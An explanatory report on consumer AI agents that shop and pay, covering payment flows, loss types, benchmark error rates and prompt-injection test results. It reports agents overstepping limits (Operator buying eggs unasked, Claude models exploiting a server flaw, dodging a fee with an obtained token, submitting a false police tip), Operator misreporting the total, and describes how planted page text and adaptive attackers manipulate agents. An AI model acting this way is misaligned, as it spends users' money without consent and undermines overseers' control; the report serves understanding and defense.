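# Consumer AI agents that spend money: safe release, usefulness and responsibility for losses

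## What happens when an AI agent buys something for you?

A consumer AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person, such as ordering headphones where a chatbot would only recommend them. Since 2025, several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have released agents that search shops, fill in checkout forms and pay with the user's card. The industry calls this agentic commerce.

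An AI agent that shops for a user can save time, but its mistakes are more serious than a bad answer in a chat because the user may not get the money back. Checking every line of every order leaves the user with almost as much work as before, but without any checks a mistake may go unnoticed until the parcel arrives. Several companies are also involved in each purchase, so it is often unclear which of them should pay when something goes wrong.

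### One grocery order, step by step

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy the ingredients for a vegetable lasagne for six, for under $60, delivered before five on Thursday. The company that offers the agent, called the agent provider, runs it on its own servers. For example, Meta gives each user of its agent Muse a separate virtual machine in the cloud, which also stores the logins for any service the user has connected (Rijo, 2026, *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*).

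Once the agent has a goal and some constraints, it searches web pages or a retailer's catalogue for products. It weighs price, stock, delivery time, the seller's reputation and the return policy against what the user asked for. *AI shopping assistants*, a guide for retailers from the payments company Stripe, describes this sequence using the example of a replacement filter for an air purifier. A filter either fits or doesn't, but shopping for a lasagne takes perhaps a dozen choices, and the user specified almost none of them. These include which cheese to buy, how much spinach to get, and whether "vegetable" rules out a jar of sauce with anchovies in it.

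The merchant, the shop that sells the food, sets the prices, tracks stock and offers delivery slots. In most of these schemes it also stays the merchant of record (the legal seller), which takes the payment and handles returns and complaints. The agent provider is then a go-between, even if its agent did all the shopping.

Once the basket is full, most current products stop and ask the user to approve that specific purchase just before the agent completes it. The user sees the items, the total and the card, and says yes or no.

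Once the user approves the purchase, the payment works much like any other online card payment. The merchant's payment processor, which handles its card payments, receives either the card details or a payment token. A token is a substitute card number that hides the real one from the agent and the merchant, and whoever issues the token can restrict its use. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that in ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, the card network issues the token after the user approves. The processor sends a payment request over a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank or company that issued the card. The issuer checks that the account is open, that there is enough credit and that nothing looks like fraud, and it answers within seconds. The merchant then confirms the order. Grocers often take the final payment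 only after packing, because loose vegetables vary in weight and substitutes vary in price, so the final charge can differ a little from the total the user approved.

The issuer ordinarily receives the merchant's name, the amount and the card or token number, but not the list of items. If the agent buys minced beef for a vegetable lasagne, the processor, the network and the issuer cannot detect the mistake. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) describes the same problem with shoes, where the total looks plausible because the price is right even though the size is wrong. The merchant knows what is in the basket but usually not what the user asked for. Only the user and the agent provider know both, which is why much of the argument about safeguards and blame concerns them.

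### Two routes to the checkout

In the browser route, the agent operates a web browser as a person would. The software captures the page as an image or reads its code, the model picks the next click or keystroke, the software carries it out, and the cycle repeats on the new page. A payments consultant described the early form of this in TechRadar's *I'm a payments expert*. The user saved the full card number, security code and addresses with the AI platform, and the agent typed them into the merchant's form. The merchant received the details as if a human had entered them and probably didn't know the customer was software. Newer products still type in card details, but they use a substitute card number. Muse, for example, can pay through Stripe's wallet, Link, which generates a one-time card for each transaction.

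The browser route's strength is that it lets agents buy from many shops, because the shops do not have to build anything. Card payments suit it well because nearly every shop takes them. Visa put its payment network inside ChatGPT in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that agents could then complete purchases at potentially any merchant that accepts Visa, whereas the company's earlier attempts had covered one retailer or a small enrolled group.

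In practice, agents cannot buy everything or buy from every shop. The TechRadar column lists checkout steps that early agents handled badly, including seat selection and delivery slots, which nearly all grocery orders have. Some companies block agents deliberately. Amazon blocks Muse from its site, according to *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026), and United Airlines said in November that it would stop agents from booking tickets. OpenAI has warned that some websites block agents unintentionally, and that fraud systems can mistake a legitimate agent order for fraud and decline or cancel it. Agents also create a security risk because they read everything on the web pages they visit, including text that somebody put there for them to find.

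In the checkout-interface route, the merchant offers a connection made for software. The agent's system sends a structured message listing the item codes, quantities and address, and the merchant's system replies with a price and delivery options. Companies have published shared standards for these messages, such as the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, so that each shop doesn't have to invent its own. According to VentureBeat, ChatGPT sends the order to the merchant's system, and the merchant accepts or declines it and charges the customer through its existing processor. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the payment details are sent separately, straight to the merchant's processor or card vault, and work only once. OpenAI's developer documentation also describes a checkout that needs no new card details. The customer picks a payment method already on file with the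 shop and confirms in ChatGPT, and the shop's own server makes the charge.

Google's equivalent uses the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard since January 2026. The protocol runs the checkout in Universal Cart, a shopping cart in Google Search and the Gemini app that holds goods from several retailers. Each retailer remains the seller (Constantin, 2026, *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*).

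Ordering through an interface prevents some mistakes, such as clicking the wrong size or missing a pre-ticked subscription box. It doesn't prevent the agent from choosing the wrong product, because an item code for minced beef is as valid as one for lentils. It also limits the agent to merchants that have joined. Providers therefore use more than one way to place orders. Rijo reported that an independent inspection of Muse's code found three separate checkout paths, one of which uses the Universal Commerce Protocol for orders at Shopify stores.

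### How much the agent does alone

Either route can serve an agent with a lot of freedom or hardly any. It helps to separate four degrees of independence.

At the lowest level, the agent only makes recommendations. For example, it names three lasagne recipes and a shop, and the user does the rest. At the next level, it fills the basket and leaves the checkout to the user. Instacart, the US grocery delivery company, began rolling out an assistant in June 2026 that fills a basket based on a conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart Reports Agentic AI Assistant Drives Bigger Grocery Orders* (2026). If the agent makes a mistake at this level, the user has to edit the basket.

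The next type is buying after approval, where the agent completes the checkout itself but needs the user to approve each purchase. Meta's Muse works this way, even when the user has already connected the shop and saved a card.

The highest degree is buying under standing permission, in which the user consents in advance to a class of purchases within stated limits and the agent doesn't have to ask again. Stripe's guide gives the pattern "Buy X when Y happens", such as when a product comes back into stock or its price drops below a threshold. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets agents buy within preset limits, dates from September 2025. OpenAI still asks for approval each time but expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, with limits by amount, category or period.

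An agent's freedom to search and its freedom to spend are separate settings, but descriptions of these products often don't distinguish between them. A Muse user can leave a request for a birthday present open for days and close the app while the agent keeps comparing options. The agent has a lot of independence in this search, but it can't spend money on its own.

As of early December 2026, the most that the big general-purpose agents do for most consumers is buy something after the consumer approves it. Meta released Muse in the US on September 8 and in the UK in November, and more than 10 million people had used it by late October, according to Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). OpenAI presented its personal agents, called dots, on September 29 and gave them a way to pay, ChatGPT Wallet, on November 13. Google opened Universal Cart in the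 US on October 15. PYMNTS's *Albertsons Lets Safeway Customers Shop Using ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Safeway customers have been able to shop for groceries through ChatGPT since August 5, and Instacart launched a new grocery assistant, Clementine, on September 9. But most consumers still say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to Sataua's report on Muse's launch, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (2026).

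### Four kinds of loss

"The agent wasted my money" can describe four quite different events. The lasagne order can produce all of them.

- (A) A thief uses stolen credentials. Someone breaks into the user's account with the agent provider, or gets hold of the stored card, and orders goods to another address. The user asked for nothing.
- (B) Planted text makes the agent buy. A product page carries a line, perhaps invisible to human shoppers, that tells AI agents to add a $40 bottle of olive oil, and the agent adds it. Security researchers call the technique prompt injection: the agent mistakes text in a page, message or file for instructions.
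- (C) The agent misreads a clear instruction. The user wrote "vegetable" and the beef arrives anyway.
- (D) The instruction was ambiguous. "For six" could mean six hungry adults or six portions on a packet. The agent took one reading and the user meant the other.

Type A is as old as the payment card, and banks have had decades to build defences against it. Agents add a new place to steal from, because a provider that stores payment details for millions of people is an attractive target. In Type B, the user's real agent makes the payment with a valid token, possibly with the user's own approval, so it looks like an ordinary purchase to the issuer. The TechRadar column also warns of whole sites designed to trick agents into a fake checkout. These belong under Type B too, because the seller's page misleads the agent.

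Types C and D don't require a criminal. Type C is plain agent error: the agent had the power to make the purchase and the merchant delivered what was ordered, but it wasn't what the user asked for. Whether type D is also an error depends on how much an agent should guess and when it should ask. The two types can be hard to tell apart. If a user wants delivery before five and the agent books a slot from four to six, either the instruction was unclear (D) or the agent ignored it (C). Many real disputes will probably be like this, with a user who remembers being clear and a provider that points to the wording.

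### Getting the money back

The usual remedy for a bad card payment is a chargeback, which reverses the payment after the cardholder disputes it with the card issuer. The issuer typically credits the cardholder's account provisionally and sends the dispute over the card network to the merchant's bank, which takes the money back from the merchant. The merchant can fight the claim with evidence, such as a delivery record. A merchant that loses the dispute is usually out the goods, the sale and a fee.

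Card networks accept disputes only on certain grounds, which are broadly that the cardholder did not authorise the payment, the goods never came, they came broken or not as described, or the merchant charged the wrong sum. Type A fits the first ground well, but Type C does not fit any of them comfortably, because the beef arrived on time and exactly as described, and the shop did everything right. OpenAI says ChatGPT Wallet users keep protections for eligible disputes, but its example is a defective item, and the beef was not defective.

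When an agent makes a mistake, the user mostly depends on what the seller will take back, which varies widely. If the agent orders shoes in the wrong size, the user pays some postage and waits an extra week. Fresh food is harder to return, and EU and UK law exclude perishable goods from the 14-day right to cancel that covers most online purchases, but the sums are small and many grocers refund complaints anyway. If the agent books a non-refundable plane ticket for June instead of July, the user loses the fare once any short cancellation window closes, because the airline has provided the seat it sold.

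A bank transfer is even harder to reverse. The user's bank sends the money directly to the recipient's account, and there is no card network dispute procedure. The bank can ask for the money back, but if the recipient refuses or has already emptied the account, the user usually loses it unless a fraud reimbursement scheme covers the case. Price is therefore a poor guide to the risk of letting an agent make a purchase. A $60 transfer to a stranger can be harder to undo than a $600 purchase of headphones from a shop with free returns.

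## How often do agents buy the wrong thing when nobody is attacking them?

How often agents buy the wrong thing depends mostly on how complicated the order is. By 2025 the better AI models almost always followed a single clear instruction, such as a colour, a brand or a price limit. They do much worse when several products have to fit together under a budget. In a test from August 2026, the best agent chose an unsuitable basket about one time in six. Both results come from mock shops, so error rates on real orders could be higher or lower.

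An agent can buy the wrong item, pay the wrong price, order the wrong quantity, or buy something when the user only wanted it to look. Researchers have measured wrong items fairly well and wrong quantities hardly at all.

### An early count of errors

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the company first tested the model without its safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: Operator sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from a batch of emails, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong item from a food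 delivery service.

Only one of the five serious errors was a purchase. OpenAI did not say how many of the 100 tasks involved buying anything, so 13% is not an error rate for shopping. The sample is also small, and a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 21% would be consistent with the result. The trial is still useful because it sorted errors by how hard they were to undo, which most later tests don't do. The food order probably cost little, but it counted as serious because a hot meal can't be returned.

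OpenAI released its next agent, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) mentions buying the wrong product as an example of a mistake but doesn't say how often it happened. Its figures measure how often the agent asked permission.

### Buying without being asked

In the best-known case of an agent spending money without consent, Operator bought a dozen eggs. The reporter Geoffrey Fowler described it in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He had asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and had logged it in to his grocery delivery accounts without thinking about the cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but that site had a $20 minimum order, so it moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

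Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, plus a $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag, for a total of $31.43. It then told Fowler that the total was $19.68, probably because the checkout screen hid some of the fees. Operator had bought the right quantity, but without permission, and had paid far more than the cheapest price it had seen. OpenAI said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

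Operator was supposed to ask before any purchase. In OpenAI's own tests, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, across all kinds of risky action, so an occasional lapse like this was to be expected. ChatGPT agent did better on payments in the July 2025 figures, asking before every financial transaction in the test and in 91% of cases overall. But a test set can't include every odd situation a user might create, such as asking the agent to "find" something on a site where it is already logged in and able to pay.

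Other models have also been too quick to buy. *ShopSimulator* (2026) tested agents in a simulated shop, with another language model playing the customer. Of the errors that Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, made at the "buy now" step, nearly 80% were purchases made without confirming the details or after the customer had explicitly said no. That figure is a share of the errors, not of all purchases.

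More recent evidence of agents going beyond their instructions comes from tasks other than shopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models on real websites and servers. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Submitting a form is technically very close to placing an order, though none of these actions was a purchase.

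Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a web form. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. In a separate case, which Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) also covers, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. A shopping agent that made the same mistake at a checkout would have bought something.

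In another case, a state agency charged a fee for querying its database, and Claude Mythos 5 avoided the fee by using a token it had obtained from the agency's public dashboard. A shopper might not want an agent to get around a paywall in their name, even if it saves them money.

Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", where Claude works around an obstacle when it can't complete a task as given. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring. Individual incidents like these don't provide an error rate, but they show how long a mistake can go unnoticed. Anthropic did not discover the false tip until September 28, more than ten weeks after the model sent it. Most people would notice an unexpected parcel much sooner, but maybe not a small monthly charge.

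### Wrong items, wrong totals and extra products

The most detailed recent numbers on mistakes in the order itself come from a study by a team at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 291 simulated online shopping and takeaway food tasks, such as setting up a new phone with accessories that fit it or ordering a group meal. Each task came with a budget and five or six coupons, some of them decoys. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with step-by-step reasoning turned on, succeeded on 61.2% of the tasks.

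That doesn't mean it bought the wrong thing 39% of the time. To succeed, an agent had to choose suitable products, stay within the budget, use the best legal combination of coupons, explain the plan clearly and report every price correctly. If it bought exactly the right things and missed a slightly better coupon, it failed. The separate scores are more useful for a shopper:

- GPT-5.5 chose products that met all the stated needs in 83.8% of tasks.
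- The final total was within the budget in 86.3%. Some budgets were ranges, so a basket could also fail by being too cheap.
- The agent reported all the costs fully and correctly in 90.4%. In the rest it left out or misstated some of the money, as Operator did with the eggs.

Between 16% and 30% of the baskets had at least one of the two failures that matter most, unsuitable products and a total outside the budget. The exact share depends on how many baskets had both, which is unknown.

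The scores were much worse with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Without it, GPT-5.5 chose suitable products in only 64.9% of tasks and met the budget in 61.9%. Providers have an incentive to use less reasoning because it takes time and computing power, and users would probably not know. Models released since this test probably make fewer errors, though how many fewer is unclear.

Baskets are much harder than single products, partly because each extra choice adds another chance of error. If an agent makes a dozen independent choices for a lasagne and gets each one right 98% of the time, the whole basket is right only about 78% of the time. The products also depend on each other. For example, a phone case has to fit the phone, and the delivery fee comes out of the same budget as the food.

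Smaller models make mistakes on simple orders too. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) tested models that anyone can download and run. Gemma4-26B and GPT-OSS both scored 0.59 out of 1 on direct purchases. GPT-OSS did better on orders with several items, at 0.67, so longer orders aren't always harder. Qwen3.5-35B reached its goal most often, but about one in nine of the products in its final carts did not belong there.

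Those extra products are close to quantity errors, the kind with the least data. ComboShoppingBench's main results have no separate score for quantity. If an agent orders two packs of pasta for a meal that needs four, the mistake may appear as an unsuitable basket, as a wrong total, or not at all.

*Shopping Companion* (2026) sorted 69 failed shopping attempts by GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, by cause. In the largest group, with 27 failures, the agent made claims it had not checked. For example, it would describe a product as "pet-safe" when the product details it had looked up did not confirm this, usually because it had guessed from the title. In the lasagne order, the agent could make the same mistake by choosing a jar called "garden vegetable sauce" without seeing the anchovies in the ingredients. In nine other failures the agent selected several products when the task called for one,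 and in seven it made up a preference that the user did not have.

Agents can get prices wrong because of the way product pages work. *SkillRL* (2026), a paper on training agents, lists typical failures in online shops, including missing a price change after selecting a size or colour, and clicking "buy now" before choosing a required option, which can produce the wrong item. Operator also misread a price when Fowler asked it to find him a cheaper internet plan. It missed a minus sign and told him about a plan for $13 a month, when the page said "-$13", meaning $13 less than he was paying.

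Some wrong orders start with a vague request that the agent fails to clarify. *RealWorldShop* (2026) penalizes an agent for recommending a product before clarifying something essential, and also for asking an impatient user too many questions. Common weaknesses in the agents it tested included failing to ask for clarification and continuing to recommend products that no longer fit after the user changed a requirement.

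These percentages may not carry over directly to real orders, which are harder than the tests in some ways and easier in others. Every task in ComboShoppingBench has at least one solution, but a real shop may have nothing suitable in stock, so the agent has to choose a substitute or give up. Real websites also have pop-ups and delivery slots. On the other hand, JD.com's puzzles with decoy coupons are harder than most people's weekly shopping. In most current products the user also sees the basket before paying, so the test scores better reflect what an agent would put in the basket than what would be delivered.

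### Which product agents choose when the user doesn't say

Many choices have no right answer that a benchmark could check. If a user asks for "a good desk lamp", the agent has to decide what "good" means, and it may tend to choose in ways that cost the user money.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied these habits with a mock shop. They took eight products from Amazon in each of eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. They showed an agent each category's products in two rows of four and told it to use its judgment and buy one. Between trials they randomly shuffled the positions and changed the prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because the changes were random, differences in what the agent bought must have come from them and not from the quality of the products.

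The first tests each had one correct answer. The newest models tested, from 2025, made almost no errors when the instruction named a budget, a colour or a brand. They were less reliable at spotting small advantages they hadn't been told to look for. Among otherwise identical products, GPT-4.1 missed a slightly cheaper one about 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed one rated 0.1 stars higher in 28.7% of trials. Mistakes became rarer as the differences grew, which is reassuring because missing a 1% discount on toothpaste costs the user only a few cents.

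The larger effects appeared when products differed in several ways at once. The researchers fitted a standard statistical model of choice, in which each product gets a score U based on its position, labels, price, rating and reviews. The chance that the agent picks product j out of the eight is then

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

An "Overall Pick" label from the shop added 1.06 to a product's score for Claude Sonnet 4, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. If the agent would have bought a product 10% of the time without the label, it would buy it 24% of the time with the label. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same label would raise the rate from 10% to 43%. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced the odds of a purchase for all three models.

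A product's position on the page also affected how often the agents bought it. Claude Sonnet 4 bought a product about 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and roughly five times as often when it was in one of the two middle places in the top row. All three models bought more often from the top row, but they differed in which columns they bought from most.

These effects can be measured in money by how much a seller could raise the price before the agent became less likely to buy than it was originally.

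| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top row | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| Gets an "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | about 33% | 67% | about 25% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 19% | 37% | 17% |

So two of the three models would pay about twice as much for the same product just because it was in the top row. A higher rating, more reviews or, in a real shop, a recommendation label can be a sensible reason to pay more, but being in the top row is at best a weak reason.

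Telling the agent to ignore position did not help much. Telling it to prioritise price as well made it more sensitive to price, but some of the position effect remained. The effects of rank and labels persisted even when the agents received a plain ranked list of product data with no web page or pictures. An agent that orders through a checkout interface can therefore still be affected, because somebody has to decide which product comes first in the list. These preferences can also change without warning, as when an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

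Position and labels also influence people, and the three models were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers in other research. Allouah and colleagues did not test people in the same mock shop, so the study can't show whether a typical user would have chosen better. The agents also had no product pages to open and no information about the user. The models are now more than a year old, and I expect the exact numbers have changed.

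### Bad deals that users don't notice

Anthropic has tested agents with real goods. In Project Vend, Claude ran a small business from Anthropic's office. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a later experiment, from December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got a $100 budget. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals with each other in the company's chat system, without checking back with anyone.

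The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods afterwards. The employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this. One employee received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. His agent had apparently judged his taste well, but it had little information and no chance to ask him questions.

Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market alongside the real one. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. For the same item, an Opus agent paid $2.45 less than a Haiku agent when buying and earned $2.68 more when selling. The average price was about $20, so the extra amount that buyers with the weaker agent paid was roughly 12% of a typical price. In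 one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. The participants were a small group of volunteers from one company. The deals in the mixed markets were also never carried out, so people may not have looked at them as closely as they would at a real bill. Still, it isn't surprising that someone who sees only the final price can't tell that a better agent would have got a lower one.

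Customer complaints are a poor way to count bad purchases. Someone who gets the wrong cheese will usually just ask the grocer for a refund, and someone whose agent paid $3 too much for a lamp may never find out. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, a consumer guide from November 2026, opens with an imagined parcel rather than a real customer's loss, but that is little evidence of how common such parcels are.

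## How well do agents resist pages and sellers that try to manipulate them?

By late 2026 the best agents ignored planted instructions far more reliably than the first ones, but no developer promises that they always will. In a small test in January 2025, 23% of attacks on OpenAI's Operator succeeded. In a larger browser test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, with its safeguards on, no attack succeeded. Attackers who get many attempts and can learn from their failures still succeed much more often than these figures suggest. There is less evidence on how agents respond to ordinary sales pressure, and most of it is older.

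### Why a web page can give an agent orders

A language model receives one long sequence of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and predicts what comes next. When an agent shops for lasagne ingredients, that sequence contains the provider's rules, the user's request and the text of the page the agent has just opened. The provider can label these parts and train the model to follow the user's instructions over the page's. But the labels are only more tokens, so the model can still follow an instruction written in a product review.

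Prompt injection looks like SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly built site runs them. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models allow no such fix, because inside the model there is no difference between data and instructions. David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using powers the outsider lacks. A shopping agent fits this description well because it can charge the user's card and it reads product pages written by people who can't.

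Attacks can use text that people can't see or text in plain view in an email, a review or a shared document. Early attacks just told the agent to do something else. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks now resemble the tricks con artists play on people, with a plausible story and a false claim of authority. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such email, which got ChatGPT to send an employee's name and address to a stranger in half of the tests.

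The damage depends on what the agent can do. In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. If the agent had access to a saved card, a similar attack could add an extra item to the basket or send a payment to the attacker, the loss called type B earlier.

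### The first products, in 2025

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 fixed scenarios that had all fooled earlier versions of the model. With no defences, Operator fell for 62% of them. Written warnings in its instructions cut that to 47%, and the final model still fell for 23%. OpenAI reviewed the remaining cases by hand and found only one truly concerning, which a separate monitor caught. Four months later, OpenAI (2025) ran the same test on a newer, much stronger model, which fell for 20%, only a small improvement.

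Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) reports an August test of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The agent ran in a mode that let it act without approval. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. Before the new defences were added, an email posing as a message from the user's employer got Claude to delete the user's emails. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate", which seems fair for an agent with a credit card.

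Fixed tests like these tend to overstate how well agents resist manipulation. Developers can train a model against known attacks, which raises its score even if a slightly different attack would still work. By November 2025 Anthropic was using an automated attacker that tried and combined known techniques, with 100 attempts in each test environment. The chart in Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* shows that 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4% succeeded when it had improved safeguards. Anthropic said that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

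### The 2026 results

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both published in September 2026, have the most useful recent figures. The second includes an appendix on OpenAI's dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Size | Could the attacker adapt? | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in a browser | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | No, the attacks were built against an older model | 2.64% of attempts without safeguards, 0% with |
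| Fable 5.1 operating a computer through its screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Yes, on the same scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, with or without safeguards |
| Fable 5.1 writing code, strongest attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Yes, on the same scenarios | 56.87% of attempts without safeguards, 12.80% with |
| GPT-6 Astra, mixed tasks | 1,810 fixed attacks | No | 8.5% chance of a success within 15 attempts |
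| Dots reading email | 16,600 attack emails in 100 simulated runs | No, but it knew the agent's rules | 0 |
| Dots, one email refined repeatedly | 100 chains, 2,638 attempts | Yes | 0 |

The browser test is the closest to shopping. Its 0% result is encouraging, but the attacks came from tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, while a criminal could refine attacks against the current one. Anthropic warned in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security.

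The coding test did not involve shopping, and its attacker had an unrealistic advantage because it had trained on the same 40 scenarios. Still, the test shows how much these success rates depend on the attacker. An earlier version of the attacking program succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. After its makers trained it for longer and on more varied attacks, it succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against the same agent. Even with safeguards on, the stronger attacker got through at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

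Another safety measure contributed to the failures. When a filter flags a request as possibly involving dangerous hacking or biology, it can pass the request from Fable 5.1 to an older model. The older models were easier to fool, and accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks in the browser test and all of the strongest attacker's successes in the coding test. A company that tests only its newest model could miss this problem.

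More capable models aren't always harder to fool either. In the browser test without safeguards, only 0.28% of attempts to manipulate Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, about a tenth of the rate for the more capable Fable 5.1.

GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% comes from a benchmark by the security testing company Gray Swan, in which attacks try to cause harms including unauthorised payments. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 27.0%. On a nearly identical set of 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, Anthropic reports 1.0% for Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts, rising to 4.1% for tasks where the agent works through a screen. Most models from other companies fell between 24% and 53%. The companies tested with different safeguards switched on, so small differences mean little. But a gap between 1% and 50% is too large to explain that way, so the choice of model clearly matters a lot for a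 shopping agent.

The results for dots look even better, since neither automated test produced a successful attack. Human testers did find weaknesses by posing as colleagues, marketplace websites and other agents, and OpenAI responded by tightening its rules on when a dot must ask the user. The remaining attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive request from the user or advanced techniques across several apps. A user can therefore reduce the risk a little by making a specific request. "Buy these six ingredients from this shop" leaves the agent fewer choices that planted text could influence than "sort out dinner" does.

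### Why a low rate per attempt can be a high risk

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but it rises to about 50% after 693 attempts. An attacker can make hundreds of attempts because posting a review or sending an email costs almost nothing.

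Attempts to manipulate an agent are often not independent. VentureBeat reported that, without safeguards, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model. If the attempts had been independent, an attacker would have had a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. In the test, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Some situations were easy to exploit, and in others every attempt failed.

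An agent can therefore have a low average failure rate but fail much more often in one scenario. In the September test where the agent worked through a screen, Claude Opus 5 was manipulated in five of 2,800 attempts, or 0.18%. All five were in the same scenario, where the rate was 5 in 200, or 2.5%. If that scenario resembled a common checkout page, the average would greatly understate the risk.

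Attempts may also not be independent, which can help the attacker. An attacker who sees why the first 50 attempts failed will make the next one better. Millions of users also run copies of the same model, so a page that fools one copy will probably fool many others. If 10,000 agents read a page that fools them 1% of the time, it would cause about 100 bad purchases on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But a provider that notices a run of suspicious attempts can block the rest.

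The zeros for dots also need careful reading, because the 16,600 emails may not be independent trials. They came from one attacking program, in 100 batches of 166. If each batch counts as a single trial, the test only shows, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a batch getting through at least once is below about 3%. That is still a good result, but much weaker than 16,600 independent trials would give, which would put the true rate below about 0.02% per email.

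### How developers harden the system

Most developers start with adversarial training: they attack the model during training and reward it for sticking to the user's request. OpenAI trained another language model to carry out the attacks. This attacker drafts a message to plant, simulates how the agent would respond, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the message, often several times. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked. Outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over them.

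GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's own automated tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But those tests use the same family of attackers that helped to train the model, so Gray Swan's 8.5% is probably a better guide to how it handles attacks from other sources.

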